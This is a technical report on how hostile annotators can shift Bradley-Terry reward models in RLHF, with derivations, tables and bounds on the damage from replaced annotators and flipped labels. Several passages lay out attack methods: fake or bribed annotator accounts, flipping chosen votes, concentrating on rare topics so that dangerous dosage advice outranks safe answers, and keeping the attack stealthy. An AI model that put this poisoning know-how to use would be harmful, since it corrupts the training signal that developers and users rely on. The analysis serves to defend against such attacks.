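# How far adversarial annotators can push a Bradley-Terry reward model

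## The Bradley-Terry reward model and what an adversarial annotator can do to it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to write responses that score well. Most developers turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired contests.

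The fit does not distinguish sincere comparisons from misleading ones, so hostile annotators' choices enter the same sum as everyone else's and move the fitted reward. How far a given share of hostile annotators can move it depends a good deal on what they are allowed to change and on how the movement is measured.

### From choices to scores

Take two responses, A and B, with true rewards r(A) and r(B). The difference Δ = r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model an annotator picks A with probability

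p = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a margin of 1 gives A about 73% of the votes, and no finite margin makes A certain to win. The randomness stands for whatever makes honest people disagree with one another, or with themselves on another day.

The formula depends only on the margin between the two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level. The 1952 version has the same ambiguity. It gives each item a positive strength, equal to e raised to the reward, and A beats B with probability equal to A's share of the two strengths. The data determine these strengths "only up to ratios" (*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). Analysts fix the level by convention. For example, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao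 (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the model's parameters to sum to zero. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the free constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. So saying that an attack raised a response's reward by 2 is meaningful only relative to another specified response.

In a sports league, each team plays enough matches that one can estimate a separate strength for each. Reward-modelling data is much sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, compare it with a public chatbot arena that put 130 language models through more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward-modelling data set is typically compared with one other response, once. A single comparison gives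 almost no information about a response's score, so the reward model has to pool information across responses through their features.

Let φ be a vector of d features describing a prompt and response together. A linear reward model scores the response as θ·φ, the sum of the features weighted by θ. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues take φ to be the input to the pre-trained network's last layer, so θ acts as a new last layer. Developers often train the rest of the network too, so the linear model is a simplification, but it keeps the algebra simple.

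Write x = φ(A) − φ(B) for the feature difference, so that the margin is θ·x, and let y = 1 if the annotator chose A and y = 0 if the annotator chose B. The log-likelihood of the whole data set is

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ y log σ(θ·x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·x)) ],

and because log σ(z) − log(1 − σ(z)) = z, it collapses to

ℓ(θ) = θ·(Σ yx) − Σ log(1 + e^(θ·x)).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

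Σ σ(θ·x) x = Σ yx.

The right side is the sum of the feature differences over the comparisons that A won, and the left side is the expected value of that sum under the model. Fitting the model means adjusting θ until the two sides are equal.

The labels affect the fit only through the vector Σyx, which has d entries no matter how many votes there are. Two data sets with the same pairs and the same Σyx produce the same reward model, regardless of who cast which vote. The fit therefore can't distinguish a hostile vote from an honest but surprising one. Penalizing or capping large weights doesn't change this, because the labels still enter the objective only through θ·(Σyx).

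If each item has a feature of its own, Σyx is the table of win totals, apart from a constant that depends on the schedule, and the first-order condition requires each item's expected wins to equal its observed wins. Bühlmann and Huber proved a converse in 1963: if win totals carry all the information about the strengths, the model must be Bradley-Terry. Their argument, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) retells it, involves a cycle in which k beat l, l beat m, and m beat k. Reversing all three results still leaves each item with one win from the cycle, so neither the totals nor the fit changes. The same holds for any features, since the three feature differences sum to zero, so an adversary who flipped these three labels would achieve nothing. Flips whose feature differences point in the same direction do add up, and each moves the sum by exactly x or −x, whatever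 the current weights are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases its attacks on this fact.

The equation may have no finite solution. If some set of weights predicts every label correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as those weights grow, so the estimate grows without bound. For models with one score per item, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits Ford (1957) with the exact condition for a finite estimate, which is that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Caps and penalties keep the estimate finite when the data alone would not.

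The slope of the logistic function at a given margin is p(1 − p). We call this the curvature, c, because it also determines how sharply the log-likelihood bends, and we use it often in the rest of the report.

| Margin Δ | Probability p that A wins | Curvature p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |

The curve is nearly forty times flatter at a margin of 5 than at a margin of 0. Where it is flat, a small change in the votes implies a large change in reward. Zhu and colleagues use this slope throughout their analysis, evaluated at a cap on how large rewards can get. For honest data, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because converting probabilities back to rewards becomes unstable when the rewards are far apart.

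### What the adversary controls

It is not hard for an attacker to submit malicious preferences. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) list several ways to do it. An attacker can sign up as an annotator on a crowdwork site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, open fake accounts, bribe annotators the developer has already hired, or put malware on a legitimate user's device that submits answers in the user's name. They also point out that preferences have no gold standard, so a reviewer who finds a strange vote can't tell malice from unusual taste.

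The weakest adversary that matters here replaces a share α of the annotators before they vote. The adversary decides how the replacements vote on the pairs they receive but can't see or alter the honest votes. If the replacements always vote for B, the probability of a vote for A falls from p to (1 − α)p.

A stronger one reads the finished data set and then flips labels. Wu and colleagues give their attacker a budget of label flips and leave the responses alone, because the developer usually fixes those in advance. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, ask for protection against every possible set of at most K flips. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, fits the language model to the comparisons directly and skips the separate reward model; its loss has the same logistic form.)

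The strongest adversary can add or rewrite comparisons. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2026) let an attacker inspect all N comparisons and then change up to εN of them in any way, including their features. They call this the Huber contamination model, although in robust statistics that name more often refers to a weaker adversary, whose bad data points arrive at random and who never sees the good ones.

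Replaced votes and flipped labels change only the right-hand side of the first-order condition, Σyx, and each can push the model only along a feature difference already in the data. An adversary who writes comparisons changes both sides and can push the model in a direction where honest annotators have supplied little or no data.

Adversarial labelling differs from ordinary carelessness. If each label flips by accident with probability ε, independently of everything else, the probability of recording a vote for A is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this form to estimate a flip rate from data. Accidental flips pull this probability from p towards one half, but never past it as long as ε is below one half. If ε can exceed one half, it can't be identified from the votes, because a flip rate of 1 − ε with all the rewards reversed predicts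 the same votes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes the same symmetry in models that give each annotator a trust parameter, positive for reliable people and negative for systematically adversarial ones. Reversing every reward and every trust parameter together leaves the likelihood unchanged. So even a model that tracks annotators individually needs some outside assumption about which of them are honest, for instance that the majority are.

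In a small example, 1,000 annotators each vote once on a pair in which A's reward exceeds B's by 1. If all vote honestly, A gets 731 votes on average. If 100 random labels flip by accident, the average falls to about 685. If an adversary instead replaces 100 random annotators and has them all vote for B, the average falls to about 658. If the adversary waits for the votes and flips 100 that went to A, the average falls to 631. Replacing annotators does less damage than flipping chosen votes because about 27 of the replaced annotators would have voted for B anyway.

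### When α and ε are the same number

The adversarial fraction α is the share of annotators who are adversarial, while the corrupted fraction ε is the share of comparisons that are corrupted. The two are equal if every annotator labels the same number of comparisons and the adversary alters only the adversarial annotators' labels. Readers may mistake "5% corruption" in a theorem, which refers to comparisons, for 5% of annotators.

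Crowdwork seldom comes out so even. If a hostile annotator supplies k times as many labels as an honest one, then

ε = kα / (1 − α + kα).

With α = 5% and k = 5, ε is about 21%. With k = 20, ε passes one half, so an adversary with one account in twenty supplies most of the labels. A cap on labels per account limits k, but it is only as effective as the developer's ability to stop one person from opening many accounts, which would raise α.

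An adversary's share of the labels can also be much higher on one topic than overall. An adversary with 1% of the annotators and 1% of the labels may be able to choose which tasks to accept. If it labels only one rare topic, it may supply most of the data on that topic, and its 1% overall share then doesn't show how much it can affect rewards there.

Even when α equals ε, the two measure different things, as the thousand-vote example showed. A flip budget of 10% counts labels that change. Controlling 10% of annotators gives an adversary less power, because some hostile votes match the honest ones they replace. With a margin of 1 and every hostile vote going to B, replacing 10% of annotators changes about 7.3% of the labels. A guarantee against any fraction ε of chosen flips therefore also covers replacing the same fraction of annotators, provided labels are spread evenly across annotators,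 though it may overstate the damage they can do. A guarantee stated for replaced annotators does not cover an adversary who can edit the database.

### Measuring how far the reward moved

The size of a deviation depends on the baseline it is measured from. Yang and colleagues compare training on attacked data with training on the same data before the attack, which isolates the adversary's contribution. Zhu and colleagues, who have no adversary in their model, compare the estimate with the true weights. That distance includes sampling error, which comes from having a finite number of honest but random votes. If the data has been attacked, the distance to the true weights includes both sampling error and the adversary's contribution.

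The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between two weight vectors. It is convenient in proofs but hard to interpret, because doubling a feature and halving its weight in both vectors changes the distance while leaving every reward the same. The distance also counts differences in every direction of feature space equally, including directions along which almost no responses vary.

The data-weighted norm repairs this by asking about predictions. If v is the change in the weights, its data-weighted norm is

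√( (1/n) Σ (v·x)² ),

the root-mean-square change in predicted margin over the n comparisons in the data. It has the units of reward, and rescaling a feature doesn't affect it. Its weakness is that it averages over the data the developer happened to collect. A change in a direction that no comparison covers has norm zero.

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 comparisons with two features, general helpfulness and caution about drug doses, 9,900 pairs of responses differ by one unit in helpfulness only, and the other 100 differ by one unit in caution only. An attack that moves the weight on caution by 3 has a Euclidean size of 3 but a data-weighted size of only 0.3. It still moves the predicted margin by 3 on every pair that differs by one unit in caution, enough to reverse any preference with a true margin below 3.

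This is roughly what a competent attacker would aim for. In Wu and colleagues' work, attackers try to promote or demote particular targets, a product or a harmful answer, against competitors, and stealth is measured by how little the model's overall test accuracy drops. Test accuracy is an average over typical pairs, and the attacker has every reason to avoid lowering it.

For such goals, the relevant measure is whether the attacked model ranks B above A when the true reward ranks A above B. Sun and colleagues argue that only the order matters for choosing among responses, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same winner. That is right for a system that samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But a small average error doesn't guarantee that the winner is good, because the highest score can go to the response with the least data. Zhu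 and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses and only honest data. The estimate converges in the data-weighted norm, yet always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward for every sample size above one.

For reinforcement learning, the size of the margin matters as well as its sign. The standard objective rewards high scores r and penalises drift from a reference model with strength β. Yang and colleagues note that, at the optimum, a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). If β is 0.1 and an attack changes the margin between two responses by 0.5, the odds between them change by a factor of e^5, about 148, even if their ranking stays the same.

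So a user of the model should care first whether the margin changes sign on the pairs of responses that the finished system will choose between, and then how much it changes. The data-weighted norm approximates the change in margin on those pairs when the annotators' comparisons resemble them. They may not, because training pushes the language model towards responses that score well, including some unlike any that annotators compared.

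## Exact calculation for one pair of responses

Suppose many annotators vote on a single pair, A and B, and A is truly better by a margin Δ. Every comparison then has the same feature difference, and the first-order condition asks for just one thing: the model's predicted win probability for A must equal the share of votes that A received. Call that share q. Only one margin satisfies the condition, the log-odds of the observed share:

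fitted margin = log( q / (1 − q) ).

Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) give the same solution for two items in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) give the equivalent result for DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. In that result, wrong labels replace the log-odds of the true preference probability with the log-odds of the recorded one.

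The problem is therefore to estimate a proportion when some of the answers are wrong, which statisticians have long studied. McCarthy (1972), in *The Effects of Discarding Inliars*, dealt with the bias that classification errors cause in an estimated population proportion. The Bradley-Terry model also converts the share to log-odds. This conversion causes most of the trouble, because the logistic curve is so flat at wide margins that a small error in the share becomes a large error in the log-odds.

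The calculation also applies to a linear reward model when a group of comparisons all have the same feature difference and no other comparisons carry information about the direction of that difference. The 100 pairs in the earlier example, which differed only in caution about drug doses, are such a group.

### Voting for the worse response

If a random fraction α of the annotators are adversaries who always vote for B, A's expected share is q = (1 − α)p. Substituting p = e^Δ / (1 + e^Δ) gives the odds

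q / (1 − q) = (1 − α)e^Δ / (1 + αe^Δ),

and taking logarithms gives

fitted margin = Δ − [ log(1 + αe^Δ) − log(1 − α) ].

The term in brackets is the margin that the adversaries remove. With 5% of annotators adversarial, it takes these values:

| True margin Δ | A's share, all honest | A's share, 5% adversarial | Fitted margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.475 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.695 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
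| 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 2.82 | 2.18 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.950 | 2.94 | 5.06 |

A's share never falls by more than five percentage points, but the loss of margin grows about fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom. This is because the margin is the log of the ratio of A's votes to B's, and B has few honest votes when the margin is large. At a margin of 5, about 7 honest annotators in 1,000 vote for B. Fifty adversaries raise that to about 56, an eightfold increase.

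A common shortcut divides the change in the share, αp, by the curvature, p(1 − p), which predicts a loss of α/(1 − p). At a margin of 1, this gives 0.19, close to the exact 0.18. At a margin of 5, it gives 7.5, more than three times the true loss, because the attack moves the fit to a point where the curvature is eight times greater. Bounds for models with many features can overstate the loss for the same reason if they divide by the smallest curvature.

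The last two rows of the table show the fitted margin levelling off. However good A is, its share can't exceed 1 − α, so the fitted margin can't exceed

log( (1 − α) / α ).

This ceiling is 4.60 when 1% of annotators are adversarial, 2.94 at 5%, 2.20 at 10% and 1.39 at 20%. It starts to matter when the true margin is around log(1/α), which is 3 at 5%. Well above that point, further differences in quality barely change the fitted margin. At 5%, for example, raising the true margin from 5 to 6 raises the fitted margin by less than 0.08.

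Some developers impose this kind of ceiling deliberately. Conservative DPO, as *C2-DPO* (2025) describes it, replaces the label "A won" with a probability of 1 − ε that A won, for some small ε. At ε = 5%, a unanimous vote produces a margin of 2.94, the same ceiling as above. If 5% of the annotators are also adversarial, the two effects compound and the ceiling drops to 2.25.

If the system only has to choose between A and B, a fitted margin of 2.82 instead of 5 does little harm, since A still scores far higher. The ceiling on the fitted margin does more harm when a response's score is the sum of several features. Suppose dangerous dosage advice lowers a response's true score by 5 points, and unusual detail raises it by 3.5. A detailed but dangerous answer should then score 1.5 points below a plain, safe one. If 5% of the annotators who judge the safety comparisons are adversaries, the penalty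 shrinks to 2.82 and the dangerous answer scores 0.68 points above the safe one. This happens even if the adversaries don't alter any comparisons about detail, and the model still ranks safe answers above dangerous ones when everything else is equal.

### When the order reverses

The model ranks B above A once A's share drops below one half. That happens when

α > 1 − 1/(2p), or equivalently α > (1 − e^(−Δ)) / 2.

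The threshold is one sixth at p = 0.6 and one third at p = 0.75. It approaches one half as the margin grows, so adversaries must make up nearly half of the annotators to reverse a pair on which honest annotators are nearly unanimous. A fraction α of adversarial annotators reverses every pair whose true margin is below −log(1 − 2α), which is about 0.11 for 5% and 0.51 for 20%.

Pairs with wide margins therefore lose the most reward but keep their order, while pairs with narrow margins lose little but can still be reversed.

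Which of these describes real data depends on how often honest annotators disagree. *ROPO* (2024) collects studies that observed preference noise of 20–40%, and *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites human error rates of 12–37% from an earlier experiment. If we read those figures as 1 − p for a typical pair, p lies between 0.60 and 0.88 and the margin between about 0.4 and 2. Adversaries making up 5% of the annotators would then reduce the margin by 0.12 to 0.36, and reversing the order would take 17% to 43% of the annotators. This is reassuring about typical pairs, but not about all pairs. An average error rate of 25% could come from a data set in which honest annotators split evenly on half the pairs and agree unanimously on the rest. That data set would contain both the pairs that are easiest to reverse and the pairs that lose the most margin.

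### Pushing the margin up

Now let the adversaries always vote for A, so that they exaggerate a difference that really exists. A's share becomes α + (1 − α)p, and B's share becomes (1 − α)(1 − p). The fitted margin rises by

log( 1 + α / ((1 − α)p) ).

With 5% adversaries, the gain is 0.07 at a true margin of 1 and 0.05 at a true margin of 5. It never exceeds 0.10 when A is at least as good as B. At a true margin of 5, these adversaries can lower the fitted margin about forty times as far as they can raise it.

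The difference arises because only 7 in 1,000 annotators honestly prefer B, so replacing a random 5% of all annotators removes, on average, a third of one vote for B. Each adversary can add a vote for B, but can remove one only by replacing someone who would have cast it. An attacker who wants to promote a poor response has the advantage here, because promoting it means shrinking the better response's margin.

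The limit disappears if the adversary acts after the votes are in and can choose which fraction ε of the labels to flip. Flipping only votes for B raises A's share from p to p + ε. Once ε reaches 1 − p, B has no votes left and the fitted margin is infinite. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe the same outcome in honest data when one item is undefeated.

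The budget this requires shrinks as the true margin grows. The adversary has to flip 27% of the votes at a margin of 1, 4.7% at a margin of 3, and 0.7% at a margin of 5. In a sample of 1,000 votes with a margin of 3, the adversary would have to flip the 47 votes for B. If the adversary instead replaced 50 annotators with ones who all vote for A, about 45 of the votes for B would remain, and the fitted margin would rise by 0.05.

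If the developer caps the margin at B, the damage is at most B − Δ, but a tight cap can bias the scores even when every label is honest. Wang and colleagues simulated honest contests among 25 items with true scores between −1 and 1. A cap of exactly 1 on each score made the fit underestimate the best items and overestimate the worst, because chance could push an estimate inward from the cap but never beyond it. Loosening the cap to 2 removed much of that bias. It would also give an adversary who flips labels more room to inflate a score, a problem that doesn't arise in their setting, where all votes are honest.

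Cleaning the data can produce the same inflation. In 1988 Copas observed that resistant fitting methods, which limit the influence of surprising answers, give coefficients further from zero than maximum likelihood does, and concluded that they need a correction towards zero. This can happen with a single pair because honest votes for the worse response are surprising too. At a margin of 3, they make up less than 5% of the total, so a developer who deletes the 5% of votes with the lowest probability under the model removes all of them. The fitted margin is then infinite, even without an adversary.

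### Inverters, coin-tossers and accidental errors

Instead of always voting for B, an annotator who wants to mislead the model can form an honest opinion and report the opposite. If a fraction α of annotators do this, A's share is (1 − α)p + α(1 − p), the formula that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* gives for a single source that sometimes reverses its answers. Accidental flips at rate α give the same share, so you can't tell from one pair's vote totals whether the flips were deliberate.

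Other annotators may ignore the question and answer at random, which makes A's share (1 − α)p + α/2. We can compare all these cases on one scale using a theorem that Hung, Jou and Huang (2016) prove in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*. Suppose a vote for A turns into a vote for B with probability η₁, and a vote for B turns into a vote for A with probability η₀. If η₀ + η₁ ≤ 1, this is equivalent to replacing a share η₀ + η₁ of the votes with votes unrelated to the truth, of which a fraction η₁/(η₀ + η₁) go to B.

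For annotators who always vote for B, η₁ is α and η₀ is zero, so the unrelated votes make up a share α and all go to B. For coin-tossers the share is also α, but half goes to each side. Inverters have η₀ = η₁ = α, which gives an unrelated share of 2α, again split evenly, so one inverter does the same damage as two coin-tossers.

The sum of the two rates also determines how much of a real difference remains in the observed shares. Economists know this from surveys in which respondents tick the wrong box. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* reports that Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton showed in 1998 that observed effects differ from true ones in proportion to this sum when errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables. For votes, a one-point increase in p raises A's observed share by only 1 − η₀ − η₁ points.

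The next table compares the strategies. Its middle columns show the change in the fitted margin when the adversary controls 5% of annotators or, in the two rows about flipping, 5% of the labels.

| Strategy | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 5 | Share needed to reverse the order at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | −0.06 | −0.41 | −1.57 | impossible |
| Invert the honest answer | −0.11 | −0.72 | −2.18 | over 50% |
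| Always vote for B | −0.18 | −0.75 | −2.18 | over 16.7% |
| Flip chosen votes to B | −0.24 | −0.77 | −2.19 | over 10% |
| Always vote for A | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.05 | impossible |
| Flip chosen votes to A | +0.27 | infinite | infinite | impossible |

At a margin of 5, inverting, voting for B and flipping chosen votes to B do almost the same damage because almost every honest annotator prefers A. Inverting an honest answer therefore nearly always means voting for B, and nearly every annotator the adversary replaces would have voted for A. The strategies differ more in damage on close pairs. At p = 0.6, an inverter honestly prefers B 40% of the time and then votes for A, which partly undoes the attack.

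This affects what we can learn from tests with random noise. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, simulates fallible annotators by drawing a choice from a Bradley-Terry model and then flipping it with a fixed probability. On a single pair, such flips shrink a wide margin about as much as the same share of coordinated annotators would. But they can't reverse the order unless the flip rate exceeds one half, whereas just over a sixth of annotators voting the same way can reverse a pair at p = 0.6. A method that preserves rankings under 20% random flips may therefore still fail when 20% of annotators coordinate.

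Researchers had to deal with the ceiling in reward modelling before anyone raised it as a security problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. In fitting the reward, they assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better. Under that assumption, A's predicted share can't exceed 95%, and a few votes for B no longer count as evidence of a small margin.

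The adjustment can work very well on the single pair. If the true margin is 5 and 5% of annotators always vote for B, the adjusted fit returns 4.95 instead of 2.82, because a tenth of the annotators tossing coins would also send 5% of the votes to B. If everyone is honest and nobody tosses coins, A's share is 99.3%, which is more than the adjusted model can predict, so the fitted margin is infinite. The result depends on having the right error rate, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues didn't explain how they chose 10%.

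Votes on one pair aren't enough to estimate that rate, because they give one observed number and both the margin and the error rate are unknown. For example, a 94.4% share for A fits honest annotators with a margin of 2.82 as well as it fits a margin of 5 with 5% of annotators voting for B. Estimating the error rate requires many pairs with different margins and an assumption about how errors vary among them. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* fits the reward on one part of the data and estimates a common flip rate on held-out comparisons, assuming that every label is equally likely to flip. That assumption fails if adversaries choose which comparisons to target.

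Copas's model for misrecorded answers also uses a single constant error rate. Hung and colleagues write out the weight it gives each observation, which shrinks as the predicted margin grows, whichever way the vote went. This protects the fit where the first table shows the largest losses, but it discards information from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

### What more votes change

So far the shares have been expected values. With n votes, A's observed share also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) if everyone is honest. Adversaries who always vote for B shift the share by αp however many votes there are. The two are equal when

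n = (1 − p) / (pα²) = e^(−Δ) / α².

At p = 0.75 and α = 5%, adversaries become a larger source of error than chance above 133 votes. This threshold is proportional to 1/α², so at α = 1% it is 25 times as high, or about 3,300 votes.

The formula also gives an earlier crossover for wider margins. At α = 5%, it gives 400 votes for a tie, 147 for a margin of 1, and 20 for a margin of 3. The last figure is unreliable because 20 honest annotators would cast only about one vote for B on average. More than a third of the time they would cast none, which would make the estimate infinite even without an adversary.

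At p = 0.75 the true margin is 1.10, and 5% of annotators voting for B reduce the expected fit to about 0.91. The usual 95% confidence interval, calculated as if all the votes were honest, then behaves as follows when A's share equals its expected value:

| Votes | Fitted margin | 95% interval | Contains the true 1.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.91 | 0.53 to 1.28 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.04 | no |
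| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.95 | no |

Collecting more votes narrows the interval around the wrong margin. A single pair can never show that the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, because any vote share strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds exactly to some margin, so the developer gets no warning from the fit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) similarly notes that the fit still converges when data violate the model's assumptions, and that what matters is the value it converges to. Here that value is the log-odds of (1 − α)p.

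Checking the votes one at a time doesn't help much either. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calculates that even someone who knows the true margin Δ, and starts from even odds that a particular vote is reversed, will misjudge whether it is reversed with probability 1/(1 + e^Δ), or 27% at a margin of 1.

Most pairs of responses get only one vote, so the relevant count is the number of comparisons that inform the same direction in feature space, which can be far smaller than the data set. In the drug-dose example, only 100 of the 10,000 comparisons concerned caution. If the true margin on those pairs is 1, the crossover for 5% adversaries is 147 votes, so with only 100, chance still causes slightly more error than the adversaries do. Collecting 1,000 comparisons about caution would cut the typical sampling error from about 0.23 to 0.07 but leave the adversaries'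 error at 0.18.

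## Upper bounds for a linear reward when labels are flipped

The fitted margin has a formula for a single pair of responses, but not when there are many features. In that case, the change that a set of flips produces still satisfies an exact equation, and each bound below follows from it in a few lines.

### An exact equation for the deviation

Each flip moves Σyx by x or −x, so it shifts the gradient of the log-likelihood by a vector that doesn't depend on the current weights. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang et al., May 2026) proves this for DPO with a linear model and, in an appendix, for linear reward models. In a neural network, the shift from a flip changes as the network trains, so the rest of this derivation applies only to linear rewards.

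Let v be the attacked estimate minus the clean estimate, and F the set of comparisons the adversary flipped. For each comparison in F, let s be +1 if the flip turned a win for B into a win for A, and −1 otherwise. Subtracting the clean first-order condition from the attacked one gives

Σ (change in predicted probability) x = Σ_F s x,

where the left sum runs over all n comparisons and the right one over the flipped comparisons only. In each term on the left, the change in probability equals the change in margin, v·x, times the average slope of the logistic function between the old margin and the new one. Call that average cᵢ for comparison i. Then

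v = H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ_F s x, with H = (1/n) Σ cᵢ x xᵀ.

Here x xᵀ is the d × d matrix of products of the entries of x, and H is the average curvature matrix. The equation is exact if both estimates are finite and H is invertible.

If every comparison has the same one-dimensional feature difference, x = 1, the equation reduces to the single-pair calculation, and the deviation is ε divided by the average curvature. For example, flipping 5% of the votes to B at a margin of 1 lowers the fitted margin by 0.24, so the average curvature between the old and new margins is about 0.21.

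### A bound on the Euclidean distance

Suppose every cᵢ is at least c. Let M = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ, which is H without the curvatures, and let λmin be the smallest eigenvalue of M. This eigenvalue is the mean square of u·x, where u is the unit direction along which the comparisons vary least.

The adversary flips at most εn comparisons, and each adds a vector no longer than max‖x‖, the length of the longest feature difference. Divided by n, their sum is therefore at most ε·max‖x‖ long. Multiplying by H lengthens any vector by a factor of at least c·λmin, so

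‖v‖ ≤ ε · max‖x‖ / (c · λmin).

The bound holds for any feature distribution and whichever labels the adversary flips. It is proportional to ε, so halving the number of flipped labels halves the bound.

Because the bound depends on λmin, it can be close for the direction with the least data, but it overstates the damage in every other direction. In the earlier example with 9,900 comparisons about helpfulness and 100 about caution, λmin is 0.01. Suppose honest annotators prefer the more cautious answer by a margin of 1, so that it wins 73 of the 100 votes. If an adversary flips 25 of those 73, the weight on caution moves by 1.07, and the bound is 1.27. If the adversary flips 25 helpfulness votes instead, the weight on helpfulness moves by about 0.013, and the bound is still 1.27.

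When there are fewer comparisons than features, λmin is zero and the bound is infinite. This can easily happen with language-model features. Yang and colleagues, for example, attack subsets of 50 and 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, where each feature vector has 768 entries.

In models with one score per item, the corresponding quantity is the connectivity of the graph that links items annotators have compared. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) bounds the error of a regularized fit to honest votes, and this bound also divides by the connectivity. When two large groups of items have few comparisons between them, connectivity is low and the error bound is large, because those few votes must determine how the two groups rank against each other.

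### A bound on predicted margins

To bound the data-weighted norm, which we'll call D here, take the equation for v, multiply by H, and take the dot product of both sides with v:

(1/n) Σ cᵢ (v·x)² = (1/n) Σ_F s (v·x).

The left side is at least cD². For the right side, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that K numbers add up to at most √K times the square root of their summed squares. With at most εn flips,

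(1/n) Σ_F |v·x| ≤ (1/n) √(εn) √( Σ_F (v·x)² ) ≤ √ε · D.

So cD² ≤ √ε·D, and dividing by cD gives

D ≤ √ε / c.

The bound no longer depends on the number of features, λmin or the length of x. If 1% of labels are flipped and c is 0.197 (the curvature at a margin of 1), the root-mean-square change in predicted margin is at most 0.51.

The last inequality in the derivation replaces a sum over the flipped comparisons with a sum over all comparisons. This adds little slack only if the attack changes margins mainly on the flipped comparisons. For the 25 flips on caution, D is 0.11, which is fairly close to the bound of 0.25.

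The bound for a single pair of responses, unlike the bound on the average, depends on the number of features, d. For a pair with feature difference z, the predicted margin moves by at most √(zᵀM⁻¹z) times D. The average of zᵀM⁻¹z over the comparisons in the data is exactly d. With 100 features, the margin on a typical pair could therefore move by up to ten times D, and the margin on a pair unlike anything in the data could move much further.

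The bound depends on the square root of ε because the adversary can choose which comparisons to flip. If hostile annotators instead receive random pairs, and their share α of the comparisons is large enough to be representative, the squared changes over their comparisons add up to about αnD² rather than the nD² that the worst case allows. The same steps then give D ≤ α/c, up to a small correction. With α = 5% and c = 0.197, this bound is 0.25, compared with 1.14 for 5% chosen flips.

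### Light-tailed features

An adversary who can choose still gains little if no comparison matters much more than the others. Call the features light-tailed if, in every direction u, the value u·x seldom exceeds a few times its root-mean-square, as with a normal distribution. The deviation is then at most of order

ε √log(1/ε) / c,

which is nearly proportional to ε.

We fix the direction of v and suppose that v·x is normally distributed over the comparisons. The adversary does best by flipping the comparisons where v·x is largest in absolute value. For a normal distribution, the largest 1% of absolute values average 2.89 times the root-mean-square, so the right side of the last equation is at most 0.01 × 2.89 × D, or 0.029D, compared with 0.1D from Cauchy-Schwarz. The next table gives this coefficient of D for several flip shares, and dividing an entry by c gives the bound on D.

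| Share of labels flipped | Any features (√ε) | Normal features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.0036 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 5% | 0.224 | 0.117 |
| 10% | 0.316 | 0.206 |

The advantage is about ninefold at 0.1% and less than twofold at 10%, so light tails help most against small attacks.

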